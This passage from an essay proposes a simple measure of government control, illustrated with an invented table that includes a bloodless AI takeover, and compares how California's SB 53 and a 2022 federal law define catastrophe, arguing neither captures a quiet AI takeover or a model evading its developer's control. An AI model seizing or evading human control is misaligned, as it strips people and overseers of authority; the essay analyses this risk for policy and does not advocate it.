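State capacity describes whether officials carry out orders, but it doesn't describe who chooses those orders. The two can be combined in a simple measure:

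control = a × b

Here *a* is the share of the lawful leaders' decisions that become orders, and *b* is the share of orders that officials carry out. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | a | b | Decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 95 percent | 90 percent | 86 percent |
| Plague kills half the population | 95 percent | 50 percent | 48 percent |
| AI takeover kills nobody | 5 percent | 95 percent | 5 percent |

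England after 1349 belongs in the middle row, though its b was probably higher for taxes and lower for wages. Egypt under Baring belongs near the bottom row. Governments can therefore survive the loss of most of their people and can lose control even when nobody dies.

Death tolls are still a good measure of how bad a catastrophe is. Each death is an irreversible loss in itself, while people have often rebuilt governments. Historians can estimate deaths even for the fourteenth century, but it is much harder to observe who controls a government, so a politician could claim that AI had captured it simply to discredit an election. Very high death tolls also destroy government capacity, as Marenia's finances showed. People care about government partly because people die when it fails, as Rodriguez's figures illustrate.

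Measuring severity only by deaths can miss a catastrophe. A bloodless takeover would score zero until the new rulers began killing, when it might be too late to resist. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, told The Debrief that AI could be an existential risk even if nobody died, because people might stop doing anything meaningful. That worry is much broader than the loss of government and even harder to measure.

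### Two legal definitions of catastrophe

American law contains both approaches. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

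A tenth of California's population is about 3.9 million people, nearly 80,000 times the law's threshold. The low threshold makes sense because the law is meant to prevent catastrophes. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

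The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a U.S. federal law, sets no numerical threshold for a catastrophic incident. In the U.S. Code, the term means a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or disruption that severely affects an area's people, infrastructure, economy or "government functions", among other things. The term can also cover an incident that interrupts government operations badly enough to threaten national security. The Act uses "existential risk" only for outcomes that would result in human extinction, and it lists emerging technologies among the possible threats.

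A month-long cyberattack on Washington that killed nobody could count as a catastrophe under the federal definition because of its effect on government. It would meet California's definition only if a powerful AI model had contributed and the damage exceeded $1 billion. An AI-made disease that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but might not count as "extraordinary" under the federal one.

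Neither definition fits a quiet takeover well. SB 53 mentions models that evade control, but only in connection with deaths, injuries or property damage. It also requires a single incident, which excludes a gradual loss of influence, and it excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The federal definition is based on disruption, but a captured government might run more smoothly than before.

The federal law has no threshold, so officials have to judge for themselves what to prepare for. The law requires the secretary of homeland security to report to Congress on these risks, and RAND (2024) produced an assessment that covered AI, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. The law requires a new report only every ten years.
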